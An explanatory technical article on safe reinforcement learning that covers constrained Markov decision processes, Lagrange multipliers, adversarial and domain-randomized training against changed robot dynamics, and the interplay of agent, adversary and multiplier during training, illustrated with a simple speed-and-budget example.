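# Training constrained agents against adversarial dynamics and action perturbations

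## What is a constrained agent, and why does a changed environment break its constraints?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many steps the agent learns a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The method suits problems where people know what they want but not how to get it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where everyone knows that the aim is to take the king but hardly anyone can spell out which moves lead there.

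A delivery robot should arrive quickly without running into people. If a single reward covers both goals, the designer has to guess how many seconds of delay one collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent on two separate scores, a reward for the task and a cost for the harm. The constrained agent maximizes the reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

Engineers mostly train such agents in a simulator, because trial and error on a real machine is slow and causes damage. No simulator matches the machine exactly, so an agent that stays within a limit in the simulator may violate it on the machine. Adversarial training is one attempt to solve this problem. While the agent learns, a second learned policy, the adversary, pushes the machine, alters its physical parameters or corrupts its motor commands, so the agent has to learn to stay within the limit despite these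 disturbances.

### Reward, cost and the price between them

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a) and a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), the rule giving the probability of each next state s′ from a state s and an action a. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. If π is the agent's policy, its expected return is

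J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has one more ingredient, a cost function c(s, a) that is never negative. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise, or it might be the energy that an electric car uses in each minute before it reaches a charging station. Replacing r by c in the formula above gives the expected cost J_c(π). The cost budget b is the largest expected cost the policy may have, and the agent's problem is

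maximize J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ b.

Many papers add up the costs of one episode (a single run of the task from start to finish) without discounting, which changes the numbers but not the structure of the problem.

Learning algorithms work best with a single quantity to maximize. The common solution is therefore to fold the cost back into the reward at a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

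min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − b).

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. If the resulting policy's cost exceeds b, the bracket is positive, and the minimization over λ raises λ. If the cost is below b, λ falls, possibly to zero. The designer therefore chooses b, which has a real-world meaning, and training finds λ. A high λ at the optimum means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to keep the cost down, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

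Replacing the constraint with a penalty is legitimate only if the penalized problem has the same value as the original, a property called strong duality. According to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an ordinary CMDP has this property under Slater's condition, which requires that some policy keep its cost strictly below the budget. The guarantee applies to the exact optimum. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that when a neural network represents the policy, the multiplier is an optimization device and does not ensure that even the average cost is within budget.

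In a minimal example, a vehicle makes one decision, choosing a speed x between 0 and 10. It receives reward x and incurs cost x + d, where d is a disturbance that makes every speed more dangerous, such as a wet road. The cost budget is 8. In the simulator the road is dry, so d = 0 and the best permitted speed is 8. Applying a multiplier to the cost leads to the same speed. If the multiplier is below 1, each extra unit of speed adds more reward than penalty, so the agent drives at 10 and exceeds the budget by 2. If it is above 1, the agent stands still. The multiplier settles at 1, where the agent is indifferent between speeds, and 8 is the only speed that uses exactly the whole budget.

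### An average, or a limit at every step

Researchers use the word "constraint" for two different things, and the difference matters a good deal once disturbances enter.

The condition J_c ≤ b restricts only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming give an example with a budget of 25 per episode, in which a policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. The multiplier doesn't correct this because it responds only to the difference J_c − b, so two policies with the same average cost receive the same penalty, however their costs are distributed across episodes.

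For some harms an average is the wrong measure. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A low average number of dropped glasses is no help to the one on the floor. Requirements like this apply to each state as the agent reaches it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, express them through a safety margin h(s), a function that is zero or positive in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones. For a mobile robot, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum clearance. The constraint is then

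h(s_t) ≥ 0 at every step t = 0, 1, 2, …

with no budget and nothing to trade. Li and colleagues call this stepwise safety and the averaged kind trajectory safety.

Several intermediate forms lie between these two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations and how they relate. For example, if the cost is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, without discounting, then J_c is the expected number of forbidden steps in an episode. The probability of at least one forbidden step cannot exceed J_c, so a budget of 0.01 caps the chance of any violation at one percent. This cap is often very loose. A policy that enters a forbidden state in one episode out of a hundred, and then stays there for 500 steps, has an expected count of 5.

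Setting b = 0 to turn the averaged form into an every-step limit violates Slater's condition, because no policy can bring the average below zero. The usual argument for the multiplier then no longer holds. Methods for every-step limits mostly work with the margin h directly.

### Why the cost breaks before the return does

Sun, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy which satisfied its constraint in training may easily violate it once deployed, because the real environment changes over time, the simulator was inaccurate, or somebody attacks the system. Such changes hurt every learned policy somewhat, but the constraint is especially fragile because of where the best policy lies relative to the constraint's limit.

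*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a problem "tempting" if some policy outside the budget has a higher expected return than the best policy inside it. Other problems are uninteresting here because the constraint doesn't lower the best achievable return. For tempting problems, the paper proves that the optimal policy's expected cost J_c exactly equals the budget b. Suppose the best permitted policy left part of the budget unspent. Before each episode, the agent could toss a heavily biased coin and, on the rare side, follow a higher-return policy from outside the budget. With enough bias, the expected cost would stay within b and the expected return would rise, so the original policy could not have been the best. The proof needs policies that can remember the result of the coin toss throughout the episode,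 and the result holds for the expected cost, not for any single run.

Liu and colleagues studied corrupted sensor readings, but their result describes the undisturbed problem, so it applies to any disturbance. An optimal agent has no slack in its cost budget, so any change in the environment that raises the policy's expected cost, however slightly, violates the constraint. The return has no such limit, so a drop from 100 to 99 matters little, but a rise in cost from 25 to 26 exceeds a budget of 25.

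In the speed example, the wet road has d = 2. The agent still drives at 8, as it learned to, but now incurs a cost of 10 against a budget of 8. Its reward is still 8, so someone watching only the reward would not notice the violation. For this reason, Liu and colleagues score an attack on a constrained agent by how much it raises the cost and whether it leaves the reward intact. They also propose an attacker that tries to raise the agent's reward. Any policy that earns more than the best policy within the budget must exceed the budget, so this attacker makes an optimal agent unsafe whenever it succeeds.

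Real agents are rarely optimal. Some finish training with a little budget unspent and may happen to absorb a small disturbance, while others are over budget before anything changes. Exceeding b by one unit also matters less when b is a rough guideline than when it is a strict safety limit. Still, training pushes agents towards the boundary because the reward is highest there.

Training with a smaller budget fixes this example, but only because the disturbance adds exactly 2 to the cost of every speed. With b = 6 and a dry road, the agent learns to drive at 6, and on the wet road its cost is 8, which just meets the original limit. On a real icy road, a fast car loses far more control than a slow one, so the extra cost depends on the policy, and no single safety margin chosen in advance is right for all policies. Sun and colleagues instead judge each policy by the worst environment in an uncertainty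 set, a collection of transition kernels that the designer considers possible. If d can be anywhere between 0 and 2, the requirement is x + 2 ≤ 8, and the robust choice is again 6. On a dry road, this agent earns a reward of 6 when it could have earned 8, and it leaves two units of budget unused.

### Disturbances at random, and disturbances that hurt

Domain randomization is the simplest way to prepare an agent for a world that differs from the simulator. For each training run, the simulator draws its parameters ξ, such as masses, friction or motor delay, from a distribution that the designer has chosen, and the agent maximizes its average return over the draws. *Physical AI* (2026) writes this objective as max_π E_ξ[J_r(π; ξ)]. The method needs no second learner. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), it helps when the real system lies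 within or near the range of the draws, but it carries no guarantee for arbitrary conditions. Wider ranges can also make the policy overly cautious, even on the robot it was meant for.

Averaging costs across environments can hide constraint violations in the harsh ones. Suppose the designer draws d uniformly between 0 and 2 and requires the average cost to stay within 8. The average cost of speed x is x + 1, so the agent learns to drive at 7. Its cost on the wettest road is then 9, and it exceeds the limit on every road with d above 1, which is half of them. Low costs in mild environments offset high costs in harsh ones, just as low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones in Tetteh and Fleming's case. The designer could require the agent to stay within budget on each draw separately, but this protects against the bad cases only if the draws include them. Random draws easily cover a single disturbance,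 but they seldom hit the most harmful combination when dozens of parameters can vary together and from moment to moment.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) considered it infeasible to list every parameter in which a simulator and the world might differ. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, they proposed treating modelling errors as extra forces on the system. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force opposing motion at the point of contact. A second policy, the adversary, learns which forces to apply and is rewarded when the agent fails. It seeks out hard cases that random sampling would reach only occasionally. It must also keep learning, because an agent trained against one fixed opponent may end up adapted only to that opponent's behaviour.

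The mathematical form is a zero-sum Markov game, a decision process with two players in which whatever one gains the other loses. At every step both players observe the state. The agent draws an action a from its policy π, the adversary draws a disturbance d from its policy ν, and the next state depends on both, through P(s′ | s, a, d). The agent's problem becomes

max over π, min over ν, of J_r(π, ν).

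For each candidate policy π, the inner minimum is the lowest return the adversary can force, and the agent looks for the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible. The problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning if the adversary has no power, but an adversary with unlimited power could stop the agent from ever completing the task, so the designer has to bound d.

This game contains no cost, so an agent that plays it well may still be unsafe. The constrained version adds the requirement that J_c(π, ν) ≤ b for every ν within the adversary's bounds. For an every-step limit, the requirement is h(s_t) ≥ 0 at all times, whatever the adversary does. In the speed example, an adversary that controls d between 0 and 2 and earns reward for the agent's cost picks d = 2 against every speed, so nobody has to work out the worst road by hand. The agent's best response is a speed of 6, the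 same as the robust choice from before.

In larger problems, both players are neural networks that learn at the same time, which causes problems that random sampling avoids. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how an adversary that learns faster than the agent can make the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. An adversary that learns badly may miss the worst disturbance, which makes the agent look safer than it is. Even a perfect adversary prepares the agent only for disturbances within the bounds. If the road is worse than the bounds allow, with d = 3, the robust agent driving at 6 incurs a cost of 9 and also breaks its budget.

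## What can the training adversary change?

The adversary's move d acts through the transition kernel P(s′ | s, a, d), and the designer chooses what d represents. It can be a push against the robot's body, a physical parameter such as mass or friction, or a direct change to the probabilities of the next states. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) distinguishes such changes to the dynamics from attacks on the agent's inputs, which distort what the agent observes but leave the dynamics unchanged. For a constrained agent, the choice of d determines the dynamics under which the constraint J_c(π, ν) ≤ b must hold.

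### Forces on the body

In a physics simulator, an outside force is one more term in the equations of motion. The next state becomes s′ = f(s, a, d), where a contains the agent's motor commands and d the adversary's forces. Pinto and colleagues built the game this way for five simulated tasks and chose by hand where the adversary could push. The table lists these points and the return of the best policy from ordinary training and from adversarial training, both tested without any disturbance.

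| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best return, ordinary training | Best return, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| Running (two-legged "half-cheetah") | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimming | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopping on one leg | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walking on two legs | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

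The two policies start from random parameters and learn in turns. The agent first plays a batch of episodes against a fixed adversary policy ν and updates π towards a higher return. Then π stays fixed while ν learns from new episodes, with a reward of −r at each step. The turns repeat until neither policy changes much. This avoids solving the whole game at every step, which would take far too much computation with continuous states and forces.

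The adversary learns for itself how to push, and the direction depends on the state. If the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further in the direction of the lean. If the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up more to stay under it and may run off the track. A push against the motion would be less harmful, because the cart could slow down.

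Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On the four harder tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average return than ordinary training, even when tested without a disturbance. The best policies differed less. With adversarial training, the best policy's return was 7 percent higher in running, 8 percent higher in walking, and slightly lower in swimming and hopping. Adversarial training therefore seems to improve poor runs more than good ones.

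The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their return than ordinary ones when each finished policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it. Another test changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction, which had stayed at the standard values throughout training. The ordinary policies lost much of their return when the friction changed, and the adversarially trained ones lost less. When both parameters changed together, the adversarially trained hopper and half-cheetah did better for most combinations, but not all. These results support the idea that forces can stand in for errors in physical parameters.

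An adversary that applies forces can imitate only some errors in mass. Suppose the agent pushes a 1 kg block with a force u, so that its acceleration is u. If the real block has a mass of 1.25 kg, its acceleration is 0.8u, the same as the lighter block's under an additional force of −0.2u. The adversary can therefore imitate the heavier block as long as 0.2u stays within its force limit. With a limit of 1 newton, the imitation fails whenever the agent pushes with more than 5 newtons, which is when the extra mass matters most. The adversary can also alternate between pushing forwards and backwards, which no change of mass would do, so force training prepares the agent for some disturbances that mass errors don't cause.

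All of these results measure only return, because the 2017 game has no cost function. A walker therefore counts as robust in these tests even if it keeps its speed on a slippery floor by swinging its legs faster than its joints can bear.

The points of attack also vary between papers. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the adversary pushes the hopper and the walker at the torso, whereas Pinto and colleagues chose the feet. The 2021 paper limits each component of the push to between −10 and 10. A "robust walker" in one paper has therefore not faced the disturbances used in the other. The method of testing against a new adversary has changed less. The 2021 paper trains one for 200 episodes against each frozen policy, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*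 (2026) still uses the same kind of test. A new adversary is a harder test than the old one, whose pushes the agent has already learned to counter.

### Parameters, kernels and the uncertainty set

A simulated adversary can also change mass or friction directly. Pinto and colleagues listed sudden changes of this kind among the adversary's possible "super-powers", but their experiments used only forces. Each value of the physical parameters ξ produces its own transition kernel P_ξ, so an adversary that chooses ξ from a list of values is choosing from a list of kernels. The designer can also specify a collection of kernels directly, for instance all those within some distance of the nominal one. Either collection is an uncertainty set. Below, U(s, a) denotes the probability distributions over next states that the set permits after action a in state s.

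Trying out every kernel over whole episodes would take too long. Robust methods instead use a value function V(s), the expected discounted return from state s onward. If the kernel is known, V satisfies the Bellman equation, according to which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The robust Bellman operator replaces this expectation with the lowest one in the uncertainty set:

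(T V)(s) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of E_p[ V(s′) ], where a = π(s).

A learner starts with any guess for V and applies T repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the worst-case return of π from each state. To compute the worst-case cost instead, the learner replaces r with c and the minimum with a maximum.

This calculation assumes rectangularity, meaning that the worst distribution can be chosen separately for each state and action. Otherwise, a choice in one state would restrict the choices in all the others, and the step-by-step recursion would no longer work. Under this assumption, the robot may be heavy in one state and light in the next.

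This makes the worst case pessimistic, as in the example of a delivery robot that carries a load of unknown weight over a steep ramp and then a windy bridge. Its cost is the number of seconds it is out of control. With a heavy load, it rolls back on the ramp for 6 seconds and drifts on the bridge for 1. With a light load, it rolls back for 1 second and drifts for 6. The total cost is 7 either way, within a budget of 8. The rectangular worst case combines the heavy load on the ramp with the light load on the bridge, for a total of 12, so the robot has to find another route or drive far more cautiously, even though no actual load would exceed the budget.

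The rectangular worst case is at least as high as the cost under any single kernel in the set, so a policy that passes the rectangular test is also within budget for every fixed load. How overcautious the test is depends on the disturbance. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, note that domain randomization fixes the kernel for a whole episode, which is a weaker condition than a worst case that can change at every step. A payload fits their description of a fixed kernel, but gusts of wind change from moment to moment, so the rectangular assumption is much closer to the truth for them.

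### The worst case over three simulators

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, combined the uncertainty set with a cost budget. To check whether changed dynamics cause constraint violations, they first trained an agent with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier on ten simulated tasks, and it kept its average cost within budget on each. When they then altered the simulated robots, the cost exceeded the budget by more as the alterations grew, and the return fell.

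Their robust CMDP comes in two versions. Both require that

max over p in U of J_c(π, p) ≤ b,

so the budget has to hold under the worst kernel. One version maximizes the return under the nominal kernel, subject to this constraint. The other maximizes the worst-case return, min over p in U of J_r(π, p). The kernel with the lowest return need not be the kernel with the highest cost, so the agent in the second version prepares for two bad worlds at once, which may not be able to occur together. In both versions, the multiplier λ responds to the estimated worst-case cost instead of the nominal cost.

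This method has no learned adversary. The uncertainty set contains the nominal simulator and two variants of it. The agent always acts in the nominal simulator, but at each step the program also computes the state that the same action would have produced in each variant. Two learned value functions, one for return and one for cost, then score all these next states. The learner combines the lowest return value and the highest cost value as V_r − λV_c.

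Mankowitz and colleagues tested six tasks, each with a change to one physical property. The tests used values that had not occurred in training.

| Task and constraint | Property changed | Values in training | Range of test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart; limit on the pole's speed near upright | damping of the cart's slider | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Same | damping of the pole's joint | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 |
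| Same | mass of the pole | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| Walking on four legs; limits on joint angles | shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 |
| Walking on two legs; limit on joint speed | thigh length | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148 to 0.21 |
| Same | torso length | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

For shin and torso length, every test value lies outside the training range, so these tests require robustness beyond what the uncertainty set covers.

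The experiments use two standard algorithms for motor control, D4PG and DMPO, with the robust calculation added. The highest possible return is 1000. Overshoot is how far the average cost in an episode exceeds the budget, or zero if it doesn't. The results are averages over all six tasks and all test values, from five training runs each.

| Worst case applied to | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
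|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| return and cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

All four agents had a multiplier, but the overshoot fell by roughly 40 percent when the worst case applied to the cost and barely changed when it applied only to the return. The version with both worst cases also had the highest return, probably because the ordinary policies cope so badly with the altered robots that caution does not lower the return there. Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a variant, only with D4PG, that averaged the return over the three simulators and kept the worst case for the cost. It came close to the full version (return 723, overshoot 0.12) but got worse under the largest changes.

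Violations remained, however. Five of the six tasks have a budget of 0.1 or 0.115, so a mean overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the budget. The two robust-cost versions differ by less than the spread between runs, and there are only six tasks, so their ranking is uncertain.

On the walker with altered thighs, the robust agents erred in the opposite direction, keeping their cost well below the budget in both the nominal and the altered simulators. Mankowitz and colleagues call such a solution overly conservative. For the agents without a robust constraint, the multiplier λ soon fell to zero because their cost was within budget in the nominal simulator. For the robust agents, λ stayed above zero even though their measured cost was within budget there too.

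This is partly because the agent acts only in the nominal simulator and gets just one step from each altered one. A walker with shorter thighs might drift over fifty steps into a posture that the nominal walker never adopts, and that posture wouldn't appear in the training data. The learner therefore extrapolates the worst-case cost from one-step samples, and the procedure never checks this estimate against full episodes of the altered robot.

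### Kernels between and around the listed ones

Kim and Sreenath argue that training on a short list of simulators can miss the worst distribution, which may lie between the listed models, and that relying on the most extreme models makes policies unstable or too cautious. They define the uncertainty set as a ball around the nominal kernel p₀. It contains every kernel whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from p₀, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is at most ε for each state and action.

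The ball contains infinitely many kernels, but a known identity reduces the search to a single number η:

min over p in the ball of E_p[V(s′)] = max over η ≥ 0 of −(1/η) log E_p₀[ e^(−ηV(s′)) ] − ε/η.

The worst distribution multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by e^(−ηV(s′)) and rescales, which shifts probability toward low-value states. Suppose two next states with values 10 and 0 are equally likely, so the nominal average is 5. If ε is about 0.11, the worst distribution has η = 0.1, gives the bad state a probability of 73 percent, and lowers the average to 2.7. Taking the minimum would give 0, but the ball includes that outcome only if ε is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Taking the minimum over a few sampled outcomes is thus more pessimistic than the worst case in the ball unless ε is large.

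The ball excludes every next state to which p₀ assigns zero probability, because the divergence would be infinite. A deterministic simulator produces only one next state, so the ball around it contains only that simulator. Kim and Sreenath therefore build the nominal distribution from an ensemble of simulators with different parameters. A neural network predicts η for each state and action, which avoids searching for the best value at every step. A separate rule samples simulators more often if the current policy does badly in them, but limits how far the sampling can move from the original distribution. The method still starts from a finite list of simulators, so training excludes any outcome that none of them produces.

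Kim and Sreenath tested their method on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load was at most 0.25 kg and the cable at most 0.5 m long. In the tests, the load was 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 m long, and the random forces were up to twice as strong. The ordinary policy crashed in 40 percent of the test flights, a policy from adversarial training in the style of Pinto and colleagues in 25 percent, and one from domain randomization in 12 percent. Kim and Sreenath's policy didn't crash, but they report 20 test episodes, and no crashes in 20 flights is compatible with a true crash rate above 10 percent. The method also has no cost or budget. Its safety result is a by-product of robust reward, and an agent with an explicit constraint would need the mirrored formula for the worst-case cost.

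### Disturbances inside a learned model

Some tasks don't have a simulator with usable parameters. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the outcome depends on the oil on the spatula, which the robot's cameras barely capture. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), the dynamics come from a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded images and actions to predict what happens next. The network compresses the images into a latent state z, a long list of numbers that have no individual physical meaning, and predicts a distribution over the next z. A second network, the adversary, shifts this distribution towards failure.

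A world model can also predict things that could never happen, and an adversary with too much freedom would exploit those predictions. Seo and Bajcsy therefore require the shifted distribution to stay within a Kullback–Leibler ball around the prediction, and the resulting states to resemble those in the training data. They set both limits using recordings held out from training. For each recording, they measure the largest gap between the prediction and what actually happened, and they choose the radius so that, for example, 99 percent of the recordings stay within it. The designer no longer has to guess the size of the uncertainty set, but the 99 percent applies only if the robot later works under the same conditions as in the recordings.

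The effect of this calibration is clearest in tests on a simulated car, for which Seo and Bajcsy could compute the true unsafe states. When random shifts disturbed the car's position, the calibrated method classified 2 percent of safe states as unsafe and missed 7 percent of unsafe ones. Doubling the radius raised the false alarm rate to 73 percent, and halving it raised the miss rate to 27 percent. Without the resemblance test, the false alarm rate rose to 76 percent.

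The result served as a safety filter, which replaces a task policy's action when that action would lead to an unsafe state. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another, and the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. One task policy failed in 54 percent of attempts, both without a filter and with one that relied on the world model's ordinary predictions. The robust filter reduced failures to 19 percent and raised successes from 44 to 73 percent. Without the resemblance test, the policy failed in 43 percent of attempts and never succeeded. On a real arm serving eggs, where layers of tape on the spatula altered the friction, the robust filter cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

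### An adaptive opponent or a fixed list

A learned adversary and a list of models are similar in that the perturbations from both can depend on what the agent does. In the method of Mankowitz and colleagues, the list is fixed, but the learner takes the worst of the three next states at every step. Domain randomization is different because its draws don't depend on what the agent does.

The adversary's ability to react matters only if the worst disturbance depends on the state. In the wet-road example, the wettest road is the worst at every speed, so a list that includes it does as well as any adversary. For the pole on the cart, the worst push changes direction with the lean. A policy that trains against a constant push from the left can learn to lean the pole left, and a push from the right will then topple it.

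Reacting also requires a good search. Taking the minimum over three simulators is exact and needs no training, but it covers only those three. A learned adversary searches a continuous range of disturbances but may miss the worst one. Seo and Bajcsy compared the two kinds of search inside the same world model. A filter that took the worst of ten sampled next states let the arm fail in 50 percent of attempts, compared with 19 percent for the filter with the learned disturbance. In the simple car the gap was much smaller, with failure rates of 3.4 and 2.1 percent under the position shifts. Ten samples can cover most of the possible next states of a car on a plane, but few of those of a sliding block in a high-dimensional latent space.

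In Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor experiment, by contrast, domain randomization led to fewer crashes than the learned force adversary. Neither experiment used a cost budget. Mankowitz and colleagues did use one, but none of the methods they compared had a learned adversary.

An adversary that reacts at every step also removes a defence that agents have in many real situations. A payload or a worn joint stays the same for the whole run, so an agent with memory can infer it from the first few movements. Schott and colleagues mention that recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, can detect changes in the dynamics this way. But an adversary can make the robot heavy at one step and light at the next, so the agent learns little about the load from its first few movements and has to be ready for both at every step.

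## How are the agent, the adversary and the Lagrange multiplier trained together?

An adversary that reacts at every step has to learn while the agent learns, and constraining the agent adds a third component to train, the Lagrange multiplier λ. Updating any one of the three changes the optimization problem for the other two.

### One loss, three learners

Without an adversary, the agent maximizes J_r − λ(J_c − b). Adding the adversary's policy ν and flipping the sign, so that the agent minimizes a loss, gives

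min over π, max over ν, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_r(π, ν) + λ (J_c(π, ν) − b).

In a "min-max-max" problem, the agent minimizes an objective that the adversary and the Lagrange multiplier maximize. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) uses this formulation, with an adversary that chooses the transition kernel.

The formula enforces the robust constraint implicitly. For any policy π and adversary ν, if J_c is above b, the loss grows without limit as λ grows. Otherwise, the loss is largest at λ = 0, where it equals −J_r. The agent can therefore avoid an infinite loss only with a policy that stays within budget against every adversary. The adversary can still lower the return of such a policy, so among these policies the agent picks the one with the highest worst-case return.

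During training, λ is finite and changes gradually, and the adversary maximizes −J_r + λJ_c for the current λ. It therefore does almost nothing but minimize reward when λ is near 0, and almost nothing but maximize cost when λ is large. The worst disturbance for the reward may differ from the worst one for the cost, in which case a single adversary cannot produce both, according to *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026). Updating λ gradually also assumes that "min over π" and "max over λ" can be swapped without changing the result. Strong duality would justify this, but it can fail when there is an adversary.

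### One round of training

In each round, the agent and the adversary first act together in the simulator for a batch of episodes, and the program records the state, action, disturbance, reward and cost at every step.

The program then updates two critics, neural networks that estimate the value functions V_r and V_c. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) keeps the critics separate because λ may change rapidly. A single critic for the combined score r − λc would be simpler, but it would be out of date as soon as λ changed. The separate estimates can be combined as V_r − λV_c with the current λ.

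The three learners then take their steps. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the adversary's, the updates are

θ ← θ + η_π · ∇_θ (J_r − λJ_c)
φ ← φ − η_ν · ∇_φ (J_r − λJ_c)
λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ · (J_c − b)).

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and each η is a step size, which sets how fast that learner changes. The agent and the adversary optimize the same quantity with opposite signs. The multiplier's update needs only the measured cost of the disturbed episodes, not a gradient from a network. A large λ makes the policy's gradient large, which can destabilize learning, so the 2020 method divides the agent's objective by 1 + λ. This shortens the step without changing which policy is best.

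Algorithms differ in how many steps each learner takes per round. Bossens and Nitanda's algorithm takes several policy steps, then updates the adversary until it is within a set tolerance of the worst-case transition kernel. It then measures the cost in new episodes and updates λ once.

### Who should learn fastest

In the usual theory, the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) explains this order in a convergence proof. If the critic learns much faster than everything else, the policy and λ barely change while it trains, so it has time to become accurate. The policy can then be trained as if the critic were finished and λ were fixed, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. A slow multiplier also responds to trends rather than to the momentary cost of a half-trained policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi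 Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the multiplier as a record of whether some earlier policy kept a state safe, so the multiplier rises if the current policy no longer does.

The min-max-max order suggests that the adversary should adapt at least as fast as the agent, because the agent minimizes the worst case for its *current* policy. Bossens and Nitanda do this with an inner loop for the adversary. However, an adversary that gets too far ahead can destabilize training, and many programs give both players the same step size. Stackelberg methods, in which one player accounts for the other's response in its own update, are another option.

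An experiment without an adversary shows that the order of learning speeds matters in practice. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains an extra function to estimate which states the agent can keep safe, at a speed between those of the policy and the multiplier. When this function learned faster, it estimated safety under the current policy instead of the safest one, and the optimization could exploit the estimate. When it learned a hundred times more slowly, λ grew very large and the policy became very conservative.

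The convergence proofs cover a multiplier that learns more slowly than the policy, but common software uses a faster one. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, checked the default settings in three public code libraries for constrained agents. The policy's step size was 0.0003 in all of them, and the multiplier's was 0.035 or 0.05, which is 117 to 167 times larger. Baelde treats these ratios as upper bounds. The libraries use a fast multiplier because a slow one leaves the agent over budget for a long time, but when the multiplier is faster than the policy, the two can oscillate.

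### The speed example as a game

In the speed example, the agent drives at speed x, earns x and incurs a cost of x + d against a budget of 8, and the adversary chooses d between 0 and 2. The loss is

−x + λ (x + d − 8).

Raising d by a small amount raises this loss by λ times that amount, so as soon as λ is above zero, the adversary increases d until it reaches its limit of 2. The adversary never lowers d, because λ can't be negative. With d = 2, the loss is −x + λ(x − 6), and the solution is λ = 1 and x = 6. This speed uses the whole budget, as 8 did on the dry road.

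Gradient steps don't lead there. Suppose the steps are so small that learning is practically continuous, and write x′ and λ′ for the rates at which x and λ change. Then

x′ = 1 − λ
λ′ = x − 6.

If the agent starts at x = 7 with λ = 1, it is over budget, so λ rises, and once λ is above 1 the agent slows down. When its speed reaches 6, λ is 2, so the agent keeps slowing to 5. It is now under budget, so λ falls to 0. Once λ is below 1, the agent speeds up until it is back at 7 with λ = 1. The exact path is x = 6 + cos t and λ = 1 + sin t, a circle around the solution. The squared distance from the solution, (x − 6)² + (λ − 1)², changes at the rate 2(x − 6)(1 − λ) + 2(λ − 1)(x − 6), which is always zero.

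The average speed over one lap is 6, which is the right answer. But the designer deploys a single policy, not the average, and that policy's speed can be anywhere from 5 to 7 depending on when training stops. At 7, its cost on the wet road is 9.

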